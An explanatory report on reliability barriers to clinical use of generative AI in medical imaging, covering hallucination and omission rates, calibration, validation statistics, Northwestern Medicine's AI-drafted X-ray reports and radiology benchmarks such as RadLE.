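# Reliability barriers to clinical adoption of generative AI for medical image analysis: interpretability, validation and trust

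## How generative models read medical images, and what "reliable" means

Medical image analysis is the use of software to help doctors read X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and other pictures of the body. For most of its history, the software has done recognition tasks, such as picking out a nodule, outlining an organ or moving a suspicious scan up the queue. Generative models instead produce new text or images, such as a paragraph of a radiology report or a picture of a brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines them as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

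Interest in generative models comes from a shortage of radiologists and a growing number of scans. Human reading is not a perfect standard either. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports that radiologists in general practice have day-to-day discrepancy rates of 3% to 5%. Whether a generative model is reliable enough therefore depends on which errors it makes, how often, and whether the doctor who receives its output can catch them.

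### Text from images, and healthy images from sick ones

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Its image encoder turns the image into a long list of numbers, and a language model then generates the answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by its probability given the image and the words so far. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of one such model, describes three stages of training. The developers first adapted a general language model to radiology reports. They then trained the image encoder on about six million image-report instances, using a method that pulls matching images and reports together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The mismatches became harder to tell from true pairs as training went on. Finally, they gave the model question-and-answer training on multi-turn clinical conversations. The model can draft a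 report from the new images, the patient's earlier scans and the clinical background. It reached the pass mark on a simulated version of the British radiologists' fellowship exam, but it is still not cleared for clinical use.

Generative models usually produce a draft report, which a radiologist checks, edits and signs. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares this to a senior radiologist reviewing a trainee's work. The same kind of model can also answer questions about an image, such as "Is there fluid around the lung?"

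The other diagnostic use works through pictures. A diffusion model learns to make images by undoing noise. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, set out, training starts from a real image and adds a little random noise at each of many steps:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · ε

Here x_t is the image after t steps, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t sets how much noise is added at step t. After enough steps only noise is left. A neural network learns to run the process backwards, one step at a time.

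To find disease this way, developers train the network only on healthy scans. *CADD* (2025) points out that this means they don't have to collect scans from many diseased patients or decide beforehand what a lesion looks like. They then add noise to a new patient's scan and have the network remove it. Because the network has learned only healthy anatomy, it should replace any tumour with healthy tissue. Subtracting this "pseudo-healthy" image from the original gives a map of differences, in which the bright patches are suspected lesions.

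The comparison picture must look healthy but also keep this patient's anatomy, and these two demands conflict, as *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* (2026) explains. If the network changes too little, the lesion remains in the "healthy" picture and disappears from the map. If it changes too much, the map highlights ordinary folds and ventricles. Wan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe both failures in *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection*, and add that scanner noise and variation in how hospitals take images can also produce large differences where there is no disease. A bright patch is therefore a candidate finding, and statisticians have built a test for whether it is more than an accident of the reconstruction.

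### Why open-ended output is hard to test

Older detection software performs one fixed task. A program for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) takes a chest X-ray and returns a score, say 0.83, and the hospital sets a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Testers can measure the program's error rates by running it on a few thousand X-rays with known answers and counting the hits and misses. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes such non-generative models as "generally considered reproducible", even where nobody can fully explain them. Generative devices, by contrast, may give different outputs for the same input, sometimes by design.

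A written report can mention any of dozens of findings, and each mention can be wrong about presence, side, severity, size or date. In *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) sort the errors into anatomical ones (putting a structure in the wrong place), pathological ones (reporting a disease that is absent, or mislabelling one) and measurement errors, such as "3.2 cm" for a 4.1 cm lesion. Automated scores that compare the report with a radiologist's text are poor at catching these errors. "Small left effusion" and "small right effusion" differ by one word, and according to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, text-similarity scores can reward this sort of fluent mistake. Consistent with this, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review of the field, finds the benchmark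 evidence more mature for classification and retrieval than for open-ended writing.

Careful testing of these models requires human readers. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected chest X-rays of 478 patients from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital and had five specialised models write a report on each. Three chest radiologists then graded six reports per patient, five from the models and one from the original radiologist, without knowing who or what had written each. To measure accuracy for each finding, the team also needed same-day CT scans as the reference and another AI program to extract the findings from the text. The reports differed greatly in length, with a median of 5 words for the radiologists' reports and 275 for those by MedGemma, a Google model.

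Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. In this report, it means a finding, measurement or comparison in the output that the image or record does not support. An omission is a real finding that the output leaves out. Lim and colleagues counted only information that could not be derived from a single frontal X-ray, such as a reference to an earlier scan or the patient's history. They classed an invented collapsed lung as a misreading. By that narrow definition, the rate ranged from 0.3% of reports for AIRead, a commercial model, to 17.4% for Microsoft's MAIRA-2. Salehi and colleagues give 8% to 15% for current systems, but acknowledge that the range mixes different ways of counting.

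*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, with three requests per image: describe everything visible, answer yes or no about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the picture). Five of the models were generative, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have both since been superseded. The models gave 15,408 answers in total, and 61.9% to 82.3% of each model's answers contained an invented finding or an omission. The study scored answers against labels that software had extracted from the original radiologists' reports, so an answer that differed from the report counted as wrong.

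Those figures depend heavily on the question asked. GPT-5.1 erred in 86.9% of its open descriptions but in 29.8% of its yes/no answers. Its error rate for differential diagnoses was 96.5%, which probably overstates the problem, since such a list is supposed to include diseases the patient turns out not to have. Errors on normal X-rays are more informative, because these images have no findings to omit and every error is therefore an invention. Gemini 3 Flash made such errors in 89.1% of its answers about normal images, and GPT-5.1 in 54.0%. Both rates are high, even allowing for the differential diagnoses they include.

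Generative models can also give different answers when asked the same question again. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, a study of small calcified deposits inside teeth, researchers submitted the same dental X-rays several times. ChatGPT gave the same answer every time for 62.5% of the images, and Gemini for 37.5%. A test result from one run is therefore only a sample of what the model might produce. Developers can reduce the randomness in some models, as Wang and Li did, but a consistent answer may still be wrong.

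Good prose is no help in spotting errors either. The Seoul radiologists rated the language of 88.0% of the reports from Lingshu, an Alibaba model, as good or excellent, against 78.1% for the radiologists' own. Yet 43.0% of Lingshu's reports drew the worst grade for accuracy, an unacceptable miss that matters clinically, against 13.9% for the radiologists. Hence the warning in *The trust gap in generative medical imaging* (2026) that "realism is not reliability". AIRead did better than the radiologists on the same measure, at 5.3%. (One of the study's authors' affiliations is the company that makes AIRead, and a national doctors' strike had overloaded the hospital's senior radiologists for part of the period.)

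Omissions are even harder to catch. A radiologist who reads "nodule in the right upper lobe" can check that lobe, but a missing sentence gives no such prompt. Lingshu failed to report any of the nine collapsed lungs in the Seoul sample, including a large one in a 26-year-old man with chest pain. A clearly written report about something else would not have alerted a reader who trusted it. The models in Wang and Li's test also missed rarer findings such as fractures (75.0%) and collapsed lungs (71.2%), while over-reporting common ones such as cloudy areas in the lung.

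### Error rates and how common the disease is

Four measures describe how a yes-or-no test errs. Sensitivity is the share of real findings that the test detects. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that it correctly reports as negative. The remaining share, which it wrongly flags, is the false positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the finding. A doctor looking at a flagged case needs this last measure, which depends on how common the disease is.

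Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% analyzes 1,000 chest X-rays from a population in which 1% have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Model raises an alarm | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Model raises no alarm | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |

Among 1,000 people, nine alarms are right and about 50 are false, so the positive predictive value is 9 out of 59, or roughly 15%. The model still meets its specification, but there are 99 healthy people for every sick one, and it wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same model raises 180 true alarms and 40 false ones per thousand patients, so 82% of its alarms are right.

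The Seoul figures show how much this matters when a model is moved to a new setting. For fluid around the lung, which 42% of those emergency patients had on CT, MedGemma had a sensitivity of 71.8% and a specificity of 75.0%, compared with 43.1% and 97.5% for the radiologists' reports. MedGemma found many more of the real cases but also flagged a quarter of the patients without fluid. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a screening population with a prevalence of 1%, the model would raise about 7 true alarms and 248 false ones per thousand people, so about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

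False alarms are more likely in a full report because it covers many findings at once. If a model checked for twelve diseases with a specificity of 95% on each, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm for 46% of patients who had none of the diseases (1 − 0.95¹²).

A model can also have a low overall error rate without having learned anything about the image. In Wang and Li's yes/no test, the right answer was "yes" 79% of the time. The open-source model LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" by default, so its error rate was only 20.9%, among the best in the group. But the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 50.0%, the same as random guessing.

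A claim that a model "rarely hallucinates" means little without the rate at which it misses real findings. Wang and Li tried to reduce invented findings by pooling the six models and accepting a finding only if enough of them mentioned it. When one mention was enough, the false positive rate was 32.9% and the pool missed 12.4% of real findings. Requiring three mentions cut the false positive rate to 5.4% but raised the share of missed findings to 53.0%. Requiring five eliminated false positives, but the pool missed 81% of real findings.

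### Calibration

A model that makes many errors could still be useful if it flagged its doubtful answers. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Older classifiers attach an explicit probability to each prediction. With a language model, the researcher usually has to ask for a percentage, which the model generates as text like the rest of its answer.

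The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to how many answers it holds:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of answers in all. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty carry an average confidence of 95%, and 45 of those (75%) are right, a gap of 0.20. Thirty carry an average of 75%, and 21 (70%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The last ten carry 55%, and six (60%) are right, again a gap of 0.05. Then

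ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14.

An error of zero would be perfect. Most of the error here comes from the confident answers, which a busy reader is least likely to check.

Wang and Li measured calibration errors from 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, an open-source model that stated 100% confidence in 89% of its answers; 73.6% of those fully confident answers contained errors. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between repeated runs was a better signal than stated confidence. They ran four models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice quiz cases. One of their measures multiplies the share of runs that give an answer by the average confidence stated with it. If option A appears in 12 of 20 runs with a mean confidence of 80%, its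 score is 12 × 80 / 20 = 48. This score gave GPT-5 a calibration error of 0.098, compared with 0.176 for the confidence stated on the first run. For the older GPT-4o, the error fell from 0.468 to 0.356, which is still poor. The team devised the score on the same 94 cases they tested it on, so the improvement may shrink on new ones, and twenty runs took GPT-5 about half an hour per case.

A model can be well calibrated without helping a radiologist identify its errors. If it states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its expected calibration error is zero, but its correct and incorrect answers all have the same score. Expected calibration error also doesn't account for findings the model never mentions, because the model assigns them no confidence.

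### From a test set to a clinic

All these numbers were measured on particular patients and scanners, and they may not hold for others. Distribution shift is a difference between those patients or scanners and the ones a model is later used on. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review of why good test results fail to carry over, cites a pneumonia detector that may have picked up signals of which hospital an X-ray came from as well as signs of disease. The usual check is external validation, which tests a model on data from outside the setting where it was developed. In a systematic review that the article cites, most algorithms did worse on external data than on data from their original setting.

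In a reader study, doctors interpret the same cases with and without the AI, which measures the doctor and AI together rather than the software alone. A prospective study sets its plan first and then follows new patients as they arrive, with the incomplete records and interruptions of ordinary work, while a retrospective study uses old cases. Prospective evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports a count of 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024 and that had documentation available, of which only 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively. The Seoul comparison and HalluCXR are both retrospective, each used images from a single institution, and neither tested a doctor working with the model's output.

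A clinician deciding whether to rely on a generated report or a marked lesion can reasonably ask for three kinds of evidence. The first is the known rates of false alarms and omissions at the clinic's own disease prevalence and on its own scanners. The second is something in the image that the clinician can check against the statement. Grounded reports try to provide this by tying each statement to a marked region of the image, and *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* names MAIRA-2 as an example. MAIRA-2 was also the model with the most unsupported statements in Seoul, although the radiologists there graded its text and not its marked regions. The third is evidence from clinical use, because a draft that is accurate on its own can still do harm if the radiologist stops looking at the scan.

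## AI-drafted X-ray reports in live use at Northwestern Medicine

Northwestern Medicine, an academic health system with 12 hospitals in the Chicago area, began giving some of its radiologists AI-drafted X-ray reports in ordinary practice in November 2023. Its researchers described the results in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a 2025 paper in JAMA Network Open, and believe theirs was the first prospective evaluation of a generative model in live radiology work. They concluded that radiologists who started from a draft finished sooner and that their signed reports were as accurate as before. The evidence is stronger for the time saving than for accuracy, mainly because serious errors are rare and measuring how often they occur takes a great many reports.

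### From the X-ray machine to the signed report

The model is small by current standards, with about 211 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) split between an image encoder and a text decoder. The team trained it on 4.2 million of Northwestern's X-ray studies, which covered the whole body.

When a technologist finishes an X-ray, a server fetches the images and the patient's most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part. It puts the earlier images on the left half of a square picture and the new ones on the right. The model also receives a short text with the name of the procedure, the reason the doctor ordered it and the time since the earlier X-ray. The model took a median of three seconds to write a draft, so the draft was nearly always ready when the radiologist opened the study.

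Northwestern's radiologists dictate into PowerScribe, starting from their own templates. The AI draft appeared there as another template, which they could call up by hand or by voice, then check, edit and sign. According to the supplement to *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, only attending (fully qualified) radiologists could use the drafts. They had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently, and other clinicians never saw the unedited text.

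The radiologists changed a good deal of the drafted text. The researchers counted the words that a radiologist added, deleted or replaced and divided by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays, so a typical 50-word chest draft had about 16 word changes. This suggests that most radiologists were not simply signing the drafts. It doesn't show how many of the changes corrected an error, because replacing "left" with "right" counts the same as replacing "heart" with "cardiac".

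### The time saving

The researchers included every radiologist who had used a draft on at least ten studies without a trainee's involvement. These radiologists had signed 11,980 drafted reports, 9,791 of them on chest X-rays. The researchers compared these with reports the same radiologists had written just before they first used the model, in the same mix of chest and other X-rays. They timed each report from when the radiologist opened the study.

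| | Before the model | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports timed | 11,980 | 11,980 |
| Mean time per report | 189.2 s | 159.8 s |
| Reports later corrected by an addendum | 16 (0.13%) | 17 (0.14%) |
| Reports re-read by other radiologists | 400 | 400 |

The mean time fell by 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could plausibly be between 8 and 51 seconds. Leaving out any one radiologist barely changed the estimate. The researchers found no evidence of a change among radiologists who did not use the drafts, which makes a department-wide cause, such as faster software or a quieter season, less likely.

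The total saving was a little over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per report. This is less than the 29.4-second estimate, probably because that estimate comes from a statistical model that averages across radiologists and types of X-ray, which gives less weight to the many chest films read by a few heavy users. Both figures are far below the gains Northwestern has mentioned in public. Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* cites unpublished early results showing gains of up to 80% for some radiologists.

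The study's main weakness is that it did not assign drafts at random. A radiologist who opened a difficult film or disliked the draft could dictate the report in the old way, and that film would not count as drafted. The earlier reports were consecutive, so they were not filtered in this way. The drafted films may therefore have been easier on average. The researchers matched the two sets for chest and non-chest X-rays and found no significant difference in the body parts shown, but neither check measures difficulty.

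The measured time also covers both looking at the image and writing the report, so a radiologist could appear faster by typing less or by looking less. The researchers acknowledge that the study was not randomised and call for experimental evidence. Randomly assigning which X-rays come with a draft would deal with the selection problem, but accuracy would still need a separate check.

### Whether the signed reports were as accurate

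To check accuracy, the team randomly selected 800 reports, half on chest X-rays and half on other X-rays. In each group, half the reports were written before the model was introduced and half began as AI drafts. Radiologists scored the reports without knowing which were which, and none scored their own. They interpreted each X-ray themselves, with earlier images available, before scoring its report from 1 to 4. A 4 meant that the report covered every finding properly, and a 2 meant that it got critical findings wrong, those that would change the patient's immediate treatment.

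Because of that order, the reviewers could detect omissions, which they could not have found from the text alone. The form also asked them to explain any disagreement, and the researchers compared omissions, extraneous content and errors of context separately. They found no difference between drafted and undrafted reports on any of these, or on the overall clinical score (P = .41). The difference in text quality was closer to the usual significance threshold but did not reach it (P = .06).

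The reviewers had no CT scans to settle disputes about the X-rays, so a subtle finding that both the original radiologist and the reviewer missed would not count as an error. The reviewers gave unanimous clinical scores to only 61.4% of the studies.

A P value of .41 means that chance could easily have produced a difference of the size observed, but it does not show that the two kinds of report are equally accurate. The team chose its sample size to detect a shift in average scores, and calculated that 351 studies in total would be enough. Even with the 800 reports it drew, the team could have missed a rise in serious errors. If AI drafts raised the rate of critical errors from 2% to 4%, a simple comparison of the two percentages, with 400 reports in each group, would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the increase.

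### How many reports it takes to rule out a rare error

Suppose a serious error occurs in a share p of reports. The chance of seeing none in n independent reports is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

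| Reports checked, with no serious error found | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75%, or 1 in 133 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 11,980 | 0.025%, or about 1 in 4,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Northwestern's reviewers checked 400 drafted reports. Even if they had found no serious errors, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 133, or about 90 of the 11,980 patients. This upper limit is higher if they found any serious errors, and higher still because reports by the same radiologist are not fully independent.

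The third row of the table would apply only if someone had re-read all 11,980 reports. The researchers instead counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to signed reports. They found 16 before drafting and 17 after, but with such small numbers the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to about double the earlier one. Addenda also record only the mistakes that somebody noticed later.

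Comparing two error rates takes even more reports than bounding one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a study would need about 23,500 checked reports in each group. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for that many second readings just for research, so it is more realistic to keep sampling and re-reading reports for as long as the tool is in use.

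### The collapsed-lung flag

Northwestern also tested whether the drafts could be used to flag collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), which can kill quickly while the X-ray waits in a queue. Between February and April 2024, the team ran software that searched each draft for mentions of the condition. RadGraph, a program that extracts clinical terms from report text, then checked that the draft reported a collapsed lung rather than ruling one out. Further rules excluded patients with a chest tube, recent surgery or an already known collapse, and drafts that described a trivial or stable one. The system ran in the background without alerting anyone, so the results show what it would have flagged but not whether the alerts would have helped.

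The system screened 97,651 studies. Of these, 33, or about 1 in 3,000, met the researchers' criteria and showed a collapsed lung serious enough for the radiologist to contact the clinical team. The system flagged 24 of the 33, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 85%. The researchers also report a specificity of 99.9%, but that figure is not very informative for a condition this rare, since a system that never raised a flag would score 100%.

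The positive predictive value is more useful, and it depends on what counts as a correct alarm. The system raised 78 flags, about one a day across 12 hospitals. The radiologist's final report confirmed a collapsed lung of some kind in 56 of those cases (72%). Thirty flags (38%) led to a call to the clinical team, and 24 (31%) met the full definition. Even 31% is tolerable with so few alerts.

In the nine missed cases, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologist had described all but one of these pneumothoraces as small, suspected or uncertain. Anyone working from one of those drafts would have had to notice the collapse and correct the text. Because the final report was also the reference standard, these figures do not include any collapsed lung that both the model and the radiologist missed.

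The case for the flag rests on speed, since it was available a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The researchers describe one patient whom the emergency department sent home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. In another case, the care team noticed the collapse only after the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.

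### Other hospitals and later studies

Northwestern's model was trained on data from the health system's own scanners, patients and radiologists and then used in the same system, so other hospitals can't assume it would perform as well for them. It did about as well as other recent models on a public set of chest X-rays from another institution, but the researchers judged it there with automated scores, not radiologists. The live results also reflect the habits of only twelve radiologists, and the busiest quarter of them read more than 900 chest X-rays each. Northwestern has since extended the approach to CT. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a conference presentation on 52,230 CT studies in which reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter, but those results come from the same institution.

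The closest independent test comes from China. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 296 patients at three hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported each chest X-ray, one starting from an AI draft and one without, and a senior radiologist then finalised the report. The junior radiologists took an average of 120.6 seconds with drafts and 147.6 without, a saving of 18.3%, which is close to Northwestern's. Both conditions used the same X-rays, so easier cases cannot explain the saving. Different people wrote the two reports on each X-ray, however, so differences in skill could explain part of it. Expert raters also scored the AI-assisted reports slightly higher for quality, at 4.36 against 4.12 out of 5.

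In that study, radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, and those without in 36.1%. Both groups read X-rays from the same patients, so they must have disagreed on at least 48 of them, and one radiologist was wrong each time. Bai and colleagues think the drafts made junior radiologists more confident, so that "possible bilateral bronchitis" became a definite diagnosis. But they used radiologists' published reports as the reference, with no independent test such as CT. The extra diagnoses could therefore be cases the unaided radiologists missed or false alarms prompted by the drafts.

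Smaller experiments suggest that time savings vary widely between radiologists. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with and without the RaDialog model. With it, one was 27% faster, one 11% faster and one 9% slower, though only the first difference was statistically significant. The overall saving was 7.8%, with an interval from −0.7% to 16.3%, so it may have been zero.

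In another experiment, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with the help of AI drafts. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that reading time fell by about one-quarter. The share of drafts that the radiologists accepted without revision rose over the course of the study. The researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, took this as a sign of growing confidence. The rise could also mean that the radiologists had begun to check the drafts less carefully, an effect known as automation bias.

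Some developers measure how good the drafts are before anyone edits them. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists compared original reports with those from the model MAIRA-X. They found at least one faulty sentence in 12.3% of the AI reports (interval 10.8% to 14.0%), close to the 11.0% (9.5% to 12.4%) in the originals. But about one AI draft in eight needed a correction, and a radiologist who doesn't know which drafts are faulty has to check them all.

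None of these is a randomised trial of patient care. Live studies can also leave out accuracy. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* followed eight radiologists who used commercial detection software in real practice, but it was designed to measure reporting efficiency, not diagnostic accuracy.

### What the systematic reviews add

Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) searched the peer-reviewed literature up to May 2026 and included 101 studies in their review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. Only five studies were prospective or took place in real workflows. The reviewers judged 15 studies to be at moderate risk of bias and the other 86 at high or serious risk. They could not pool the results because no two studies measured the same outcome in a compatible way. They rated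 the certainty of the evidence as very low for all four of their main outcomes: expert acceptance, blinded preference, safety and workload.

The reviewers had high or serious concerns about how all 68 technical validation studies handled cases where the model failed to produce a report or produced an unusable one. If researchers leave these cases out, the remaining reports look better than what a hospital would receive.

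Acceptance by experts is a particularly weak guide to safety. In the largest chest X-ray study that Huang and colleagues discuss, readers accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They marked missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports, and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%. Several readers graded the same reports, so the 8,580 ratings for each source provide much less information than ratings from 8,580 separate patients would. Similar caution applies to the Korean results in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, where a panel of seven thoracic radiologists judged more than 85% of a model's reports acceptable.

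The evidence on workload is also mixed. In one brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. In another, radiologists took 18.3 seconds when they edited AI-written impressions (the short conclusions at the end of a report) and 12.2 seconds without the AI. Checking and correcting text that is only a sentence or two long can take longer than writing it.

Figures from an earlier review of nine studies look much more alarming. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as "Hallucinations 44%, misdiagnoses 55%, missing details 66%". These are almost certainly the percentages of studies that observed each problem at least once, not the percentages of reports affected, because four, five and six out of nine are 44.4%, 55.6% and 66.7%. A study with one hallucination in a thousand reports would count the same as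 a study with 500, and a study that never looked for hallucinations would count as having none.

*Large language models in radiology reporting* (Artsi, Klang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that review, covers 15 studies. Four tested models that write a full report from an image. The other 11 tested models that turn a radiologist's written findings into an impression, which is an easier task with different risks. An error rate averaged over both tasks would not describe a system like Northwestern's.

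### Why text-overlap scores miss dangerous errors

Many studies of report drafting rely on automated scores because re-reading X-rays is slow and expensive. The most common scores measure how many words or short phrases the generated report shares with a radiologist's report on the same image. BLEU, developed for machine translation, is based on the share of word sequences in the generated report that also appear in the radiologist's report. ROUGE, developed for summaries, mainly measures the share of word sequences in the radiologist's report that the generated report reproduces.

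Suppose the radiologist wrote: "Heart size is normal. There is a small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." Two models then produce these drafts:

- Draft A: "Heart size is normal. There is no pneumothorax. No pleural effusion."
- Draft B: "Small collapsed lung on the left. Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. No fluid around the lungs."

Draft A is dangerous because it misses the collapsed lung, while draft B is correct in every detail, yet scores based on matching words or two-word sequences would rank draft A far higher. In draft A, 10 of the 11 words (91%) match the reference, compared with 4 of the 16 in draft B (25%). For two-word sequences, the match is 80% for draft A and zero for draft B.

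Automated scores are flawed because they give every word about the same weight, although "no" can reverse a diagnosis and "there" carries almost no information. Most sentences in X-ray reports also just state that something is normal, so a model can score well by reproducing these stock phrases and leaving out the one abnormal finding. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* makes the same criticism. Artsi and colleagues likewise concluded that automated measures put too much weight on style, and three of their 15 studies had used no other kind.

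Newer scores extract the clinical findings from each report and compare them. RadGraph, which Northwestern used for its collapsed-lung flag, also provides such a score, and it would detect that draft A rules out a finding reported in the reference. But these scores still treat one radiologist's report as correct, even where it omits a finding. RadGraph's developers also built it for chest X-rays, and the Northwestern team knew of no equivalent for the rest of the body, where its model's drafts needed the most editing.

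## General-purpose AI models asked to diagnose from images

Northwestern's model was built for one task and trained on the health system's own X-rays. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are also vision-language models, but their makers train them on text and images of every kind and sell them for almost any task. Anyone can upload a scan to one and ask what it shows. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found widespread use of these apps for difficult cases. The newest models read scans far better than those of 2023, but their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) can overstate their ability, and their stated confidence is a weak guide to whether they are right.

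### From GPT-4V to the models of 2026

GPT-4V let ChatGPT take images as input in 2023. In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) tested it on 206 scans from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, all chosen because the diagnosis was clear. They submitted each image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. The 412 responses contained 258 findings that were not in the image. In 33 cases the finding was impossible for that kind of image, as a broken wrist would be on a chest X-ray. GPT-4V mistook one CT image of a healthy 30-year-old woman for an X-ray of a foot and diagnosed a bunion. It correctly diagnosed 8.3% of the images without the patient's details and 29.1% with them.

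One early test was more encouraging. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 56 of 95 quiz questions (59%) from a 2024 radiology conference, which the researchers judged comparable to two senior radiologists. With 95 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

Datta and colleagues built RadLE to be harder. Two radiologists chose 50 difficult cases from X-ray, CT and MRI, each with a single image and one unambiguous diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case. Experts scored the answers without knowing their source, giving a full mark for an exact match and half a mark for a partly correct one. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* describes how the lab repeated the test two months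 later with a newer Google model.

| Reader | Score on the 50 RadLE cases |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025), average of three runs | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, one run through the web interface | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

These figures come from deliberately hard cases, so they would be a poor estimate of accuracy on routine images. They are also based on single images, whereas a radiologist at work can scroll through a whole CT scan and look up the patient's history.

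RadLE 2.0, the 2026 successor, has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of correct diagnoses among the models, nearly matching the radiologists. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

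The main score is lower than the accuracy because it takes confidence into account. Each model rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 4 and may also answer "I don't know". At the highest confidence, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, while "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum for 200 cases is 2,000. A model that answers every case at the highest confidence and gets 110 right and 90 wrong scores 10 × (110 − 90) = 200. If it had answered "I don't know" on 50 of those cases, including 40 it got wrong, it would have had 100 right and 50 wrong and scored 500. Its accuracy would be lower, but it would be a safer tool. The RadLE team found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

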